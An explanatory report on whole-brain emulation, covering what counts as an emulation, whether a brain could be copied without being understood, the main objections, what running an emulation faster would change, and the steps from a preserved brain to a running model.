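# Whole-brain emulation without a full understanding of the brain, and what running one faster would change

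## What a brain emulation is, and what "faster" and "capacity" mean

A whole-brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces the cause-and-effect processes inside a particular brain, at some chosen level of detail, closely enough to behave as that brain did. Nobody has yet made one of a human brain. Science fiction has long used the idea under the name "uploading". After a workshop at Oxford, Sandberg and Bostrom turned it into a technical roadmap, *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008). *Everything and More*, a philosophical paper on the technique's prospects, mentions human-level artificial intelligence, superintelligence and immortality as goals, while many neuroscientists mainly want a brain they can experiment on freely. In May 2026 the Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, estimated that human emulation was a few decades away and thought a small animal's brain could be emulated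 within several years.

The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, the cells that carry its signals. Channels in a neuron's membrane let electrically charged ions flow in and out, and when the cell receives enough stimulation it fires a brief electrical pulse called an action potential, or "spike". At the synapse, the junction with another neuron, the spike triggers the release of a chemical that makes the next neuron more or less likely to fire. Whether that neuron fires depends on the balance of hundreds of such inputs, according to the Queensland Brain Institute's *Action potentials and synapses*. Synapses also grow stronger or weaker with use. According to BrainFacts' *How Neurons Communicate*, all perceptions, thoughts and behaviours result from combinations of these signals. The case for emulation relies heavily on this, because a model that reproduced the signalling accurately should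 reproduce the behaviour too.

The basic proposal is to scan a brain, build a model from the scan, and run the model. In the version that most researchers have in mind, technicians preserve a dead brain chemically, cut it into very thin slices, and image each slice finely enough to show individual synapses. Software then traces the neurons from slice to slice, works out which connects to which, and estimates how each one responds to its inputs. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, describes each digital neuron as something like a formula that turns inputs into outputs, with at least hundreds of adjustable numbers even in a simple case. Researchers cannot observe how neurons fire in dead tissue, so they also need recordings from living brains to set these numbers. Running the model means applying the formulas repeatedly, each time computing the network's next state from its current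 one. The model also needs a body and surroundings, because people cut off from sensation or movement develop intellectual and perceptual deficits within a few days. Sandberg and Bostrom would give it a simulated body in a virtual environment or connect it to a robotic body.

Two claims often accompany this proposal. The first is that engineers could emulate a human brain without a theory of how it produces thought, and the second is that an emulation would become more capable if it ran faster. On the first, Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish functional understanding (why a piece of the brain has the organisation it has, and what it contributes) from component knowledge (what the parts are, how they connect and how each responds to signals). They hypothesise that an emulation needs a great deal of component knowledge but rather little functional understanding. This depends on whether the emulation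 can summarise events below some scale without changing what happens above it. The two claims are connected because someone who has copied a mind without understanding it would struggle to redesign it, but could still move it to faster hardware.

### Emulation and simulation

This report distinguishes emulation from simulation, though the two words are near-synonyms in ordinary usage. An emulation matches a system's outputs by reproducing the internal processes that caused them, while a simulation can match them by any means.

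Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, illustrate this with a language model that someone has trained on a person's diary. The model picks up the writer's style and opinions and can produce convincing new entries. Then somebody asks it about a childhood event that the diary never mentions. Most likely it makes up a plausible answer, whereas an emulation of the writer's brain would either retrieve the memory or report that there was none. The trouble lies in how little a diary contains: far too little information to pin down the state of the brain that wrote it, so that a great many different brains could have filled the same pages. (People invent memories too, of course, and a faithful emulation would presumably go wrong in the ways the original did.)

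Sandberg and Bostrom also give a stricter version. Let x(t) be the state of the brain at time t and I its inputs. One rule gives the next state, and another gives the behaviour that an observer sees:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t)).

The model has its own state X(t), update rule F and output rule G. It simulates the brain if it gives the same outputs, within some tolerance, when it starts from nearly the same state and receives the same inputs. It emulates the brain if F is also the same as the brain's update rule f, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of states. This condition rules out a model that works quite differently but has an output rule that makes its outputs match the brain's.

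Taken literally, the definition is too strict for brains. Even three neurons can form a chaotic system, in which two copies that start almost identically soon diverge, and no model will start in exactly the right state. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a looser standard. Brains work despite being noisy, and if the model's errors are smaller than that noise, its course is practically indistinguishable from one the original might have taken. Such an emulation would say the kind of thing the person might have said, though it would not predict what they will say on a given day. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses a similarly relaxed notion, a simulation of internal processes detailed enough to reproduce approximate patterns of behaviour.

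Stanford's Digital Brain Project, described in The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), is not an attempt at emulation in this sense. It plans to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people. The scanners will measure blood flow and magnetic fields, which are too coarse to show single neurons. The resulting "digital twin" may predict brain activity very well, but its training would not require it to work the way a brain does. The vocabulary is unsettled even among specialists. Schons, who led the work on the 2025 report, writes in the essay that large language models are not brain simulators, but told the Allen Institute that in a sense they are.

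A model can qualify as an emulation without being a good one. Zanichelli and colleagues propose a "minimal brain emulation", which sets minimum requirements for features such as the accuracy of a model's wiring, its variety of cell types and its capacity to change with experience. A model that meets them is a candidate, and how well its predictions match a real brain is measured separately, as a number. To count as "whole brain", a model must include at least 90% of the neurons in the original.

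### Levels of success

"Emulating a brain" can mean anything from making a good inventory of its parts to enabling a person to survive as an emulation. Sandberg and Bostrom arrange the possibilities in a rough hierarchy, and it helps to know which level an argument is about.

| Level | What it requires | Question that arises there |
|---|---|---|
| 1a. Parts list | An inventory of the brain's components at one size scale, with their properties and interactions | Is component knowledge enough, without functional understanding? |
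| 1b. Complete scan | A high-resolution three-dimensional scan of a whole brain | What does a scan leave out? |
| 2. Brain database | Scan and parts list combined, with one model object for each object in the brain | How does a scan become a model that runs? |
| 3. Functional brain emulation | A running model with basic brain-like activity, such as deep sleep or waking | How far have worm and fly models come, and how fast could a larger model run? |
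| 4. Species-generic emulation | The full range of behaviour and learning typical of the species | Does a speed-up leave thinking and learning intact? |
| 5. Individual emulation | Activity closer to one particular brain's than to any other's, with most memories and skills | What could one person's mind do with much more time? |
| 6a. Social role-fit emulation | The ability to fill a particular role, such as a human job | How much could a fast worker get done in a slow world? |
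| 6b. Mind emulation | Conscious experience of the kind the original brain would have had | Does a faster emulation have more experience, and does that count morally? |
| 6c. Personal identity emulation | Being a continuation of the original person | Has the person survived? (Neither claim depends on the answer.) |

The first three levels are only milestones on the way to an emulation. The claim that emulation doesn't require a full understanding of the brain is that a good enough parts list and scan, plus the rules by which the parts affect one another, will take a project from there to level 4 or 5 even if nobody can explain why the result thinks. A simple test of level 5 for an animal is whether somebody who knew the animal can recognise it in the emulation.

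The claim about speed means little below level 4, since a model that can only drift between sleep and waking gains little from doing so faster. Above level 5, the levels no longer form a sequence. Sandberg and Bostrom set the top three aside as poorly understood and hard to test, and say that it is not obvious how they relate to one another. An emulation might be able to do a job (6a) without being conscious (6b). Everything about its output would then still hold, but the moral questions about its experience would not arise.

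### Speed

Let the speed-up factor, s, be the number of seconds of brain activity that the computer works through in one second of outside time. At s = 1 the emulation keeps pace with a living brain. Its subjective time, the time that its own processes count off, is then

subjective time = s × outside time.

"Subjective" time here means time on the emulation's own clock, and the term doesn't imply that the emulation feels anything. Whether a thousand subjective hours are a thousand hours of experience is a question for level 6b. In a uniform speed-up, every process in the emulation runs faster by the same factor.

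The factor can be below 1. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China used about 14,000 graphics processors to run a model with as many neurons as a human brain. Schons reports that it simulated about five minutes of brain time at 1/120 of natural speed, or about ten hours of computing. The model was not an emulation, because the team had to guess most of the wiring from a coarse brain scan, but it gives an idea of the speed at which large models have started. Sandberg and Bostrom likewise expected early emulations to run slower than brains if computing power was the scarce resource.

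Discussions of fast minds usually focus on very large speedups. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gives examples, which Milan quotes at length in *On the potential of superfast minds*. At ten thousand times human speed, an emulation could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in a working day.

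These are accurate as conversions of time. With s = 10,000, three seconds become a little over eight hours, about the time it takes to read a book. A four-hour afternoon becomes 40,000 hours, or 4.6 years, about as long as many doctorates take. With s = 1,000,000, an eight-hour day becomes eight million hours, or a little over 900 years. These years include nights and holidays, so an emulation that sleeps as its original did would not work the whole time.

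Bostrom's most vivid example is less exact. A friend drops a teacup, and an emulation running at ten thousand times human speed watches it sink towards the carpet for "several hours". A cup takes about 0.45 seconds to fall one metre, which would be 75 minutes for the emulation. The friend would have to drop it from nearly six metres up for the fall to last three hours. The error is harmless, but it is a reason to check the multiplication each time, because large factors make almost any figure sound plausible.

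The multiplication gives a number of hours. Whether 4.6 years of those hours would produce a thesis depends on who uses them and for what.

### Capacity

Bostrom calls a human-like mind at very high speed a "speed superintelligence". Chalmers assumes that speed and intelligence are independent, so going faster with no other relevant change does not count as becoming more intelligent. This disagreement is at least partly about what words mean. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, notes that one can be a better baker by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, or baking better ones. "More capable" is similarly ambiguous, and for a fast emulation it has at least four meanings that need separating.

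Suppose an emulated translator finishes one page an hour by her own clock, and her operators raise s from 1 to 100. Her work per subjective hour, which is the rate she notices, stays at one page if the change of speed alters nothing else. Her publisher notices her work per outside hour, which rises from one page to a hundred, provided she never has to wait for anybody.

When there is a deadline, the measure is instead the hardest task she can finish in time. Suppose the publisher wants a 500-page novel in twelve hours. She could not do it at s = 1, but at s = 100 she has 1,200 subjective hours, or fifty days, and can finish at ten pages a day. In general, a deadline D hours away gives her s × D subjective hours.

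The remaining measure is the hardest task she could manage with unlimited time. In this case, the publisher sends a text in a script that nobody has ever deciphered and sets no deadline. The measure depends on whether she would ever succeed, and its definition doesn't include s, because with unlimited time a slow emulation has as many subjective hours ahead of it as a fast one. The claim that a faster emulation is more capable could therefore be true for the novel but false for the script.

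## The argument that a brain can be copied without being understood

The usual argument that engineers could emulate a brain without a theory of thought is that a brain consists of parts, and each part changes according to its own state and the signals it receives from other parts. If engineers know the state of every part at one moment, and the rule by which each kind of part changes, they can compute the brain's state at the next moment, and then the one after that. The computation would then produce whatever the brain would have gone on to do. Sandberg and Bostrom accordingly ask for a database of the necessary low-level facts about a brain and the local update rules that take it from one moment to the next.

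Their formal definition of emulation helps to show why "local" matters. It requires the model to share f, the rule that turns the brain's state x and inputs I into its next state. Finding f sounds like understanding the whole brain, but f breaks down into small rules, one for each part i:

x_i(t+1) = f_i(I_i, x_i(t), states of the parts that act on i).

A scan shows which parts act on part i, and experiments on parts of the same kind show what its rule f_i is. Neither step requires an explanation of memory, language or reasoning. An engineer could in principle fill in all the rules and run them together without being able to say what f as a whole does.

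Sandberg and Bostrom give the example of groups of neurons that sometimes fire in rhythm, which may be how the brain binds separate features into one concept. The builders of an emulation don't need to know whether this is true. If the rhythm arises from the properties of the neurons and their connections, a correct model of them will reproduce the rhythm and whatever function it has.

### A chip copied from photographs

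Something like this has happened with a computer chip, the MOS 6502. It was the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64, and a nearly identical chip ran Atari's game console. Engineers laid out the 6502 by hand in the 1970s, and *The MOS 6502 and the Best Layout Guy in the World* reports that the paper designs are long gone. According to Archaeology Magazine, knowledge of how the chip worked had disappeared too.

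James, Silverman and Silverman (2010), in *Visualizing a Classic CPU in Action*, describe how they recovered the 6502's circuit. They photographed the chip's surface, stripped the chip down to its bottom layer, photographed that, and traced the shapes in each layer. They then used a few simple rules about how the layers connect to produce a list of transistors and wires. They made eight errors in more than 20,000 components and corrected each one as they went. When they fed the list to a fairly generic transistor simulator, the simulation worked as a 6502.

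In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) then treated the simulated chip as if it were a brain. The simulation ran too slowly to play games on, so they studied the chip while it started up *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. They had a perfect wiring diagram of all 3,510 transistors and a recording of every one, the kind of data neuroscientists wish they had for a brain.

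They learned surprisingly little from the standard methods. When they disabled transistors one at a time, losing any of 1,565 made no difference, and losing any of 1,560 stopped all three games. Some transistors were needed for only one game, such as *Donkey Kong*, but they do basic jobs, such as helping to add numbers, that aren't specific to that game. The activity of others closely tracked the brightness of the latest pixel, though those transistors had no direct part in setting it. A statistical analysis of all the transistors together did pick out the chip's clock and the signal for reading and writing memory. But none of these results showed what a student of electrical engineering learns, which is that the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it, carries it out on numbers held in registers, and moves on to the next.

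People could therefore copy at least one complex machine exactly from its parts, even though the methods neuroscientists use on brains did not explain how the copy worked. This supports the logical point that copying and explaining are different achievements. But the example understates how hard it would be to copy a brain. Jonas and Kording themselves note that a transistor's behaviour is deterministic and was known beforehand, while neurons are noisy and vastly more complex. The chip also has one type of transistor, while the human brain has hundreds of types of neuron. The photographs of the chip therefore had to supply only the wiring, whereas a brain scan leaves much of how each neuron behaves still to be discovered.

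The chip's designers had also made sure that small variations in voltage wouldn't matter, as long as each signal clearly counted as a 0 or a 1. Brains evolved without any such requirement. Unlike a chip, a brain also rewires itself with use. And the people who copied the chip knew what a correct copy should do, because its instruction set was common knowledge.

### What the argument assumes

Sandberg and Bostrom list their assumptions openly, partly so that experiments can prove them wrong. Six matter here.

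| Assumption | What it says | What follows if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Computability | An ordinary computer can compute the brain's activity, or at least everything in it that affects behaviour | No software emulation can work, however detailed, though some other kind of machine might |
| No need for whole-system understanding ("non-organicism") | Knowledge of the parts and their interactions is enough | Emulation has to wait for a theory of the mind, and loses its main attraction |
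| Scale separation | Above the level of atoms there is a scale below which details can be summarised | Every model coarser than atoms is at best a simulation |
| Component tractability | Scientists can understand the parts at the chosen level well enough to model them | The database has entries but no reliable rules for updating them |
| Simulation tractability | A computer that somebody could really build can run the model | Emulation is possible in principle and nobody can do it |
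| Brain-centredness | Accurate behaviour needs the brain and some of the body, but not a model of the entire body | The project must scan and model much more tissue |

If the computability assumption is false, the whole approach fails, but if brain-centredness is only slightly wrong, the remedy is to scan and emulate more of the body. For example, some learned control of movement seems to reside in the spinal cord, so an emulation with a generic cord might spend subjective months relearning how to move. Scanning the cord too would add almost no work, because it has only about 13.5 million neurons.

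The assumptions about scale, components and computing must also all hold at the same level of detail. If behaviour depended on the positions of individual molecules, it would not help that biologists could describe whole neurons and computers could simulate them. Much of the disagreement about emulation is about whether there is any level at which all three assumptions hold.

### Scale separation

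Astronomers can predict the Earth's orbit without knowing anything about its weather. The New England Complex Systems Institute's *Separation of scales* uses this as an example of scale separation, because the planet's details average out and its orbit can be calculated as if it were a single point.

Sandberg and Bostrom give the example of a laser, in which enormous numbers of atoms interact with an oscillating electromagnetic field. A user sees light in a few patterns, called modes, which grow and fade. The atomic interactions and the modes differ enough in size and speed that physicists can write accurate equations for the modes without including individual atoms. An ordinary computer has the same property, which is why a software emulator can track bits and ignore electric currents.

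Turbulence in a fluid has structure at every size, so there is no gap between scales at which to stop, and events at small scales keep affecting the large ones. According to Sandberg and Bostrom, predicting the large-scale flow therefore requires simulating the entire microscale. Hillerbrand (2015), in *Explanation Via Micro-reduction*, compares the laser and turbulence in more depth. Nobody doubts that both systems consist of their small-scale parts, but this yields good predictions of large-scale quantities only for the laser.

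Sandberg and Bostrom accept that whole-brain emulation is infeasible if brains resemble turbulence, with no scale below which detail can be ignored. They also think that a simulation of every particle would plausibly succeed, so by "infeasible" they must mean that it would take far too much computation. If brains resemble lasers, there is such a scale, but it could lie in a number of places. A simple model of a synapse's effects might be enough to replace its detailed chemistry. If not, an emulation might still be able to track concentrations instead of individual molecules.

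Some neuroscientists think that no clean cut-off exists. Borjan Milinkovic, who developed the view with Jaan Aru, explains it in Research in Estonia's *A new theory of biological computation might explain consciousness* (2026). In a conventional computer, the program can be separated from the hardware. In a brain, he argues, causes run through ion channels, the branches of neurons, circuits and whole-brain rhythms all at once, so changing the "implementation" changes the "computation". He suggests that this entanglement saves energy. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) describes the view as a very strong claim that a change of activity at one scale alters the entire computation. The philosopher Rosa Cao holds a related view, described in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), that the brain's metabolic and information-processing functions run simultaneously and are hard to separate.

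This is a serious challenge to coarse models, but it is less clear that it applies to detailed ones. A model that includes ion channels, branches and circuits computes their effects on one another, so it would include the entanglement that Milinkovic describes. To rule out emulation, the entanglement would have to continue down through proteins to single molecules and have effects larger than the brain's own noise. Milinkovic gives reasons to expect tight coupling between scales, but no measurement of how far down it goes. His main concern is that a digital procedure may lack consciousness however capable it becomes, which bears more on what an emulation would experience than on what it would do.

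### Eleven levels of detail

A scale makes it easier to discuss where the cut-off might lie. Sandberg and Bostrom use one with eleven levels, adapted from a proposal by the neuroscientist John Fiala. From level 4 downwards in the table, each model tracks everything the previous one does and adds something.

| Level | What the model tracks |
|---|---|
| 1. Computational modules | Information and the operations on it, as in classic AI |
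| 2. Brain region connectivity | Regions as functional modules, joined by a wiring plan typical of the species |
| 3. Analog network population model | Average activity of neurons or groups of neurons, and their connections |
| 4. Spiking neural network | Individual spikes and changing synapses, often with integrate-and-fire neurons (which add up inputs and fire at a threshold) |
| 5. Electrophysiology | Ion channels, currents and voltages in separate compartments of each neuron |
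| 6. Metabolome | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and products of metabolism |
| 7. Proteome | Concentrations of proteins, and how active the genes are |
| 8. States of protein complexes | How proteins have assembled |
| 9. Distribution of complexes | Where in the cell the assemblies sit |
| 10. Single molecules | The positions or random behaviour of individual molecules |
| 11. Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules |

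Modelling the brain at a finer level requires less understanding but more computing power. To build a model at level 1, somebody must know what each area of the brain computes, which is the functional understanding that emulation was supposed to avoid. At level 10, the basic mechanics are well understood, but the model needs an enormous amount of data and computing. The data also change from a small amount of very complicated information to a huge amount of simple information. As the model becomes finer, the claim that emulation needs little understanding therefore becomes more plausible, but it also becomes more doubtful that anyone could run the model.

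At the 2007 workshop behind the roadmap, an informal poll favoured levels 4 to 6. Two participants had more hope for coarser models, and two thought parts of levels 8 and 9 might be necessary at first. Fiala thought capturing an individual brain would take at least level 4, and a full account of what neurons compute probably needed level 6 or finer. The poll is weak evidence about brains because it recorded only the opinions of people who had come to a workshop on brain emulation, but later work has mostly discussed the range it favoured.

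Zanichelli and colleagues put the requirement near the finer end of that range. Their "minimal brain emulation" needs neurons with several compartments, interacting systems of neuromodulators (chemicals that change how neurons and synapses respond), connections that grow and disappear, and a time resolution of microseconds or better. That rules out the simple integrate-and-fire neuron. Eighteen years after the workshop, though, specialists still could not say how much detail an emulation needs. The paper calls the choice of essential variables a strictly empirical question, and describes the importance of many candidates, including particular proteins and the non-neuronal cells called glia, as poorly understood.

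For the same reason, the first successful emulation might have to be more detailed than later ones. Its builders would not yet know what they could safely leave out.

Sandberg and Bostrom concede that "brain emulation cannot be achieved without some functional understanding", though accounts of their argument often omit this. Researchers need theories to decide which data are relevant. For example, some synapses are "silent" because they lack a certain receptor in their membrane, but they look the same as working ones under an electron microscope. Only someone who already knew what that receptor does would think to stain the tissue for it. Researchers also need some understanding of high-level behaviour to test a model, since otherwise they couldn't tell a good emulation from a bad one.

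They hold that an emulation project needs a broad understanding of low-level processes and an understanding of some higher-level ones, but nothing close to a full theory of the mind. This claim is weaker than the slogan that one can copy a brain without understanding it, and much more plausible.

### The emulation argument

Chalmers turns the idea into an explicit argument for human-level artificial intelligence:

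1. The human brain is a machine.
2. Before long, we will have the capacity to emulate this machine.
3. If we emulate it, there will be artificial intelligence.
4. So, unless something prevents people from using their capacities, there will be artificial intelligence before long.

He uses "machine" to mean a complex system whose parts obey laws and interact in lawful ways. He thinks other organs clearly fit that description and sees no reason to make an exception for the brain. "Before long" means within centuries. A "defeater" is something that stops people from using a capacity they have, such as a war or a decision not to proceed.

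The argument depends mostly on its second premise, which Chalmers supports in two ways. The first is that computers can simulate microphysical processes as closely as one likes, so they can simulate anything made of such processes. This does not require scale separation, because one can always simulate the underlying physics, but it shows only that an emulation is possible given unlimited computing. The claim that we will be able to emulate a brain "before long" therefore depends on his second reason, which is that science keeps getting better at describing and simulating biological machines and shows no sign of reaching a limit. That is a reasonable extrapolation, but it does not establish even the century in which emulation will become possible.

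Critics have attacked each premise. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued from Gödel's theorem, a result about the limits of formal systems, that people are more sophisticated than any machine. The physicist Roger Penrose holds that thought relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce, and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that the brain does not work by applying rules to symbols. Chalmers replies that Penrose and Dreyfus still allow the brain to be a mechanism of some kind, in which case engineers might build an artificial system that uses the same kind. This reply preserves his conclusion about artificial intelligence but not the case for emulation as software, because a device that exploits special quantum processes is not a program that one can move to a faster computer.

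The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block object to the third premise, arguing that a system could duplicate a person's behaviour and still lack understanding or consciousness. Chalmers disagrees, but he sets the dispute aside for this argument by defining intelligence by behaviour. The remaining objection is that something non-physical acts on the brain and changes what it does. Chalmers is sympathetic to some forms of dualism. He sees little evidence for this one but doesn't consider the matter closed.

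He also concludes that emulation is not an "extendible" method, one that users can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Past a certain point, a better emulation of a brain is a more accurate copy of the same brain. Its owners could run it on faster hardware or try to modify it, but greater accuracy alone would not make it cleverer than the original.

### Chaos, hidden memories and uncomputable processes

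Chaos does not rule out the project, because the looser standard of emulation allows a copy to drift from its original. A small error in the starting state sends the emulation down a different path, but one the person might have taken. An error in the update rules is worse, because it can change which paths are available. The difference is like that between getting one day's weather wrong and getting the climate wrong. An emulation of a patient man may lose its temper on a day when he wouldn't have, but if it does so every day, the model is wrong.

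A related worry is that tiny events can have large effects. Sandberg and Bostrom acknowledge that stimulating a single neuron can influence an animal's decision about what it senses. *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding* (2010) reports that in the cortex of living rats, one extra spike in one neuron leads to about 28 further spikes in other cells. This is a problem for models that average over groups of neurons. It is more encouraging for models at level 4 and below, which represent every neuron. If every stray spike triggers many others, the exact pattern of spikes must be very noisy, and a brain that works reliably can't depend on all of it. The paper concludes that the cortex probably relies mainly on how often neurons fire. If so, an emulation could get many individual spikes wrong without harm.

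The evidence is mixed. Some synapses strengthen or weaken according to the order in which two neurons fire, with a precision of less than five milliseconds, so timing seems to matter at least for learning. Some parts of a synapse also contain so few molecules that a chance collision can decide what happens next. Sandberg and Bostrom would handle this randomness by adding random numbers with the right statistics. That should work unless the apparent noise carries hidden information, and they find no evidence that it does.

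Memory might also be stored partly in the states of molecules inside neurons, which a map of connections would miss. Biology gives this objection some support, since chemical processes within a neuron can perform computations over periods from less than a millisecond to weeks, and lasting changes in synapses require changes in gene activity. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom counted about 200 chemicals with a role in changing synapses, and didn't know whether a model could capture every form of learning without simulating genes. They would go down to level 7 if necessary. Simulating the extra chemistry may take less computation than it sounds, because gene activity changes over minutes to hours and a model could update it far less often than voltages. Much of the chemistry may also be redundant, with many reactions serving a few core functions.

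The reply is sound for running the model, but getting the information is harder. The roadmap estimates that up to 35,000 types of protein might take part in signalling, many in several altered forms. A scan would have to record whichever of these hold the memories. So the objection, if correct, doesn't undermine the logic of emulation, but it could make emulation impractical for a long time.

One of two challenges to computability is that brains are analog. Their voltages and concentrations vary continuously, while a computer stores numbers with finite precision. In theory, a machine that used continuous quantities with perfect precision could compute things that no ordinary computer can, but brains are much too noisy for that. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that adding bits to a digital approximation eventually brings its error below the natural noise. For example, 14 bits can divide a range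 of 100 millivolts into steps of about 6 microvolts, and they cite background noise of tens of microvolts in brain recordings.

The other challenge, from Penrose, depends on fragile quantum states. Estimates for ions and for microtubules (tiny tubes inside cells, where some theorists locate the effect) suggest that such states break down within 10⁻¹³ seconds or less. Neural activity is about ten orders of magnitude slower. Defenders of the idea have proposed mechanisms that might protect the states for longer. If they are right, emulation would need a quantum computer, perhaps one with 10¹⁶ quantum bits. Sandberg and Bostrom rate this as very unlikely, and nothing in the known behaviour of neurons seems to require it. They add that if well-made emulations kept failing for no apparent reason, that would be some evidence for uncomputable processes.

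### The objection from neuromodulators

The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum accepts, for the sake of argument, that the brain is physical and that a computer could compute all its events. His objection in *Everything and More* concerns the level of detail. People find emulation attractive, he says, because it promises to let them avoid the hopeless task of understanding the mind by copying the connectome, the map of which neurons connect to which. But the connectome leaves out the serotonin, dopamine and other chemicals that modulate neurons. These can silence an entire circuit or change how a neuron fires. In the worm *C. elegans*, every neuron and synapse is subject to them. Drugs can quickly make a person sleepy, excited or calm, probably without changing a single connection.

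Mandelbaum thinks this leaves two options. The first is that the properties that matter for the mind lie below the level of the neuron. He argues that builders would then need to know and upload far more than enthusiasts assume, and emulation would lose its advantage. The second is that the "biological theory" of consciousness is true, and experience depends on the specific hardware of brains. An emulation on a computer would then have no experience.

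Block does not claim that the biological theory is correct, only that it has not been ruled out. One argument for it comes from an experiment in which people briefly see twelve letters in three rows. They can report three or four letters from whichever row the experimenter then picks, but only three or four in total when asked for all the letters. Block infers that they experienced all twelve but could access only a few, so being conscious of something must involve more than being able to report it. Other philosophers dispute that reading.

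The first half of the critique succeeds against a project that copies only the connectome, but Sandberg and Bostrom do not propose that project. They consider it very likely that an emulation must include even neuromodulators that nobody has discovered yet, and say that modelling all such interactions is probably crucial. The critique also confuses facts about the brain's components with a theory of how the brain produces thought. A finer model does require more facts about what each chemical does to each type of cell, but on the eleven-level scale the need for such a theory shrinks as the model becomes finer. The objection still shows that there is a very large amount to learn about the components alone, with hundreds of modulators to characterise.

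Mandelbaum's second, more unusual objection is that uploads might not do anything. He suggests that wanting something seems to involve feeling a certain way. If uploads have no feelings, they may have no desires, and without desires they would not act. On some theories they wouldn't have beliefs either. They would be "giant calculators" that nobody understood or knew how to motivate.

Whether this follows depends on what feelings contribute to behavior. In a brain, hunger or curiosity leads to action through physical events in neurons, and an emulation that includes the relevant chemistry would reproduce those events and the resulting actions. If a model sat idle, it would not be behaving as its species does, and its builders would have reason to look for a missing component. An upload could be accurate in every physical respect that matters and still do nothing only if feelings affected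 the brain in a way that a model of its physical parts leaves out. That is close to the strong dualism for which Chalmers finds little evidence, and it contradicts the physicalism that Mandelbaum grants at the start.

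## Turning a scanned brain into a running model

Microscopes show how neurons connect in dead tissue far better than they show how the cells behaved in life, which causes most of the difficulty in building an emulation. The table covers the steps from preserving a brain's tissue to running a model of it.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | Where errors enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixation | A brain at the moment of death | Tissue that chemicals have hardened in place | Decay or damage before the chemicals reach every part |
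| Slicing or expansion | Fixed tissue | Very thin sections, or a swollen gel | Lost, torn or distorted tissue |
| Imaging | Stained sections or gel | Millions of images | Too little detail to follow the thinnest fibres |
| Tracing | Images, aligned with one another | Three-dimensional shapes of neurons, with their synapses | Misaligned images, broken neurons, wrongly joined neurons |
| Proofreading | Traced neurons | A corrected connectome | Mistakes that nobody notices or has time to fix |
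| Cell typing | Shapes, connections and any molecular labels | A type for each neuron | Categories that are too broad, proteins that nobody labelled |
| Parameter setting | Wiring, cell types and recordings of activity | A model that runs | Many different settings that fit the same data |

### From tissue to wiring map

In animal experiments, technicians pump preserving chemicals through the brain as the animal dies, then remove the brain. They usually stain it with osmium or another heavy metal, which makes cell membranes visible under an electron microscope. A synapse is 200 to 800 nanometres wide, but the thinnest axons, the fibres that carry a neuron's spikes to other cells, are only about 50 nanometres wide. Researchers therefore want each point in the image to cover no more than 10 to 20 nanometres of tissue.

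Electron microscopes can image only a thin layer at a time, so technicians either cut the tissue into sections 30 to 100 nanometres thick or shave a block a few nanometres at a time and image each new surface. Even rare errors matter when tracing an axon through these images. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that an axon one millimetre long runs through 50,000 images at a spacing of 20 nanometres. A tracing program that failed only once in 50,000 images on average would have a 63% chance of losing that axon somewhere along the millimetre. Some human axons are far longer, running from the top of the brain to the lower spine.

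Expansion microscopy enlarges the tissue instead. Technicians embed it in a gel like the absorbent material in nappies, then add water so that it swells, routinely to between 4 and 16 times its original width. Ordinary light microscopes cannot separate details much less than 250 nanometres apart, but they can show synapses once the tissue has swollen enough. In 2025, researchers using a version called LICONN traced neurons in mouse tissue about as accurately as others do with electron microscopes. Imaging a thousandth of a cubic millimetre took them 6.5 hours, and at that rate a whole cubic millimetre would take about nine months. But they used a fairly cheap standard microscope, and faster ones exist.

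Software then aligns the images and identifies which points belong to the same cell. Its typical mistakes are "splits", which break one neuron into pieces, and "merges", which join two neurons into one. In an emulation, a split would remove connections and a merge would add some that the brain never had.

People correct these mistakes by hand, which is the slowest step. According to Schons, a fruit-fly neuron takes 20 to 30 minutes, while a mouse neuron, which has many more branches, can take 40 hours or more. PATHFINDER, a tool that Google Research released in 2025, reduces this work by assembling candidate neurons from fragments and rejecting any with biologically implausible shapes. Its developers report that it speeds up proofreading 84-fold, to about 67,200 cubic micrometres an hour. At that rate, a cubic millimetre would still take almost 15,000 hours. Because PATHFINDER has learned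 what neurons normally look like, it might also reject a real but unusual one, which would matter most when copying a particular person.

The research organisation E11 Bio makes neurons easier to tell apart. Viruses carry genes for a random mixture of marker proteins into each cell, so two fragments with the same mixture probably belong to the same neuron, even if the section between them is missing. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that with 25 markers, each either present or absent, only about 10 million of the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would share their mixture with a cell they connect to. Delivering the genes is a bigger problem, since a recent virus designed for injection into the bloodstream reaches only 5 to 20% of brain cells. A person would also have to receive the viruses before death, because only living neurons can make the proteins.

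Sorting the neurons into types requires some knowledge of their chemistry, and electron microscope images give little information about it because they are grey. Expanded tissue is better for this because technicians can wash it with antibodies that make chosen proteins glow. The LICONN team labelled proteins that distinguish excitatory synapses, which make the next cell more likely to fire, from inhibitory ones, which make it less likely. They also trained a program to predict the locations of some synaptic proteins from the structural image alone, which could reduce the number of staining rounds a large project needs.

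### What a wiring map omits

A finished wiring map is like a circuit diagram with the component values missing. It might show that one neuron makes twelve synapses onto another, but not how strongly each synapse acts. Researchers can roughly estimate that strength from the number and size of the synapses, and a spike's travel time from the length and thickness of the axon. They have no similar way to infer the ion channels in a neuron's membrane or the receptors at its synapses, and two neurons of the same shape can behave quite differently if these differ.

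The map may entirely miss some of the ways cells influence one another. Gap junctions, which connect cells electrically without a chemical synapse, are only about 2 nanometres wide and hard to identify with an electron microscope. Neuromodulators can spread beyond the synapse that releases them, so the wiring does not show every cell they reach. Researchers have sensors for about 12 to 15 of the hundreds of these chemicals. The images show glia but not their activity.

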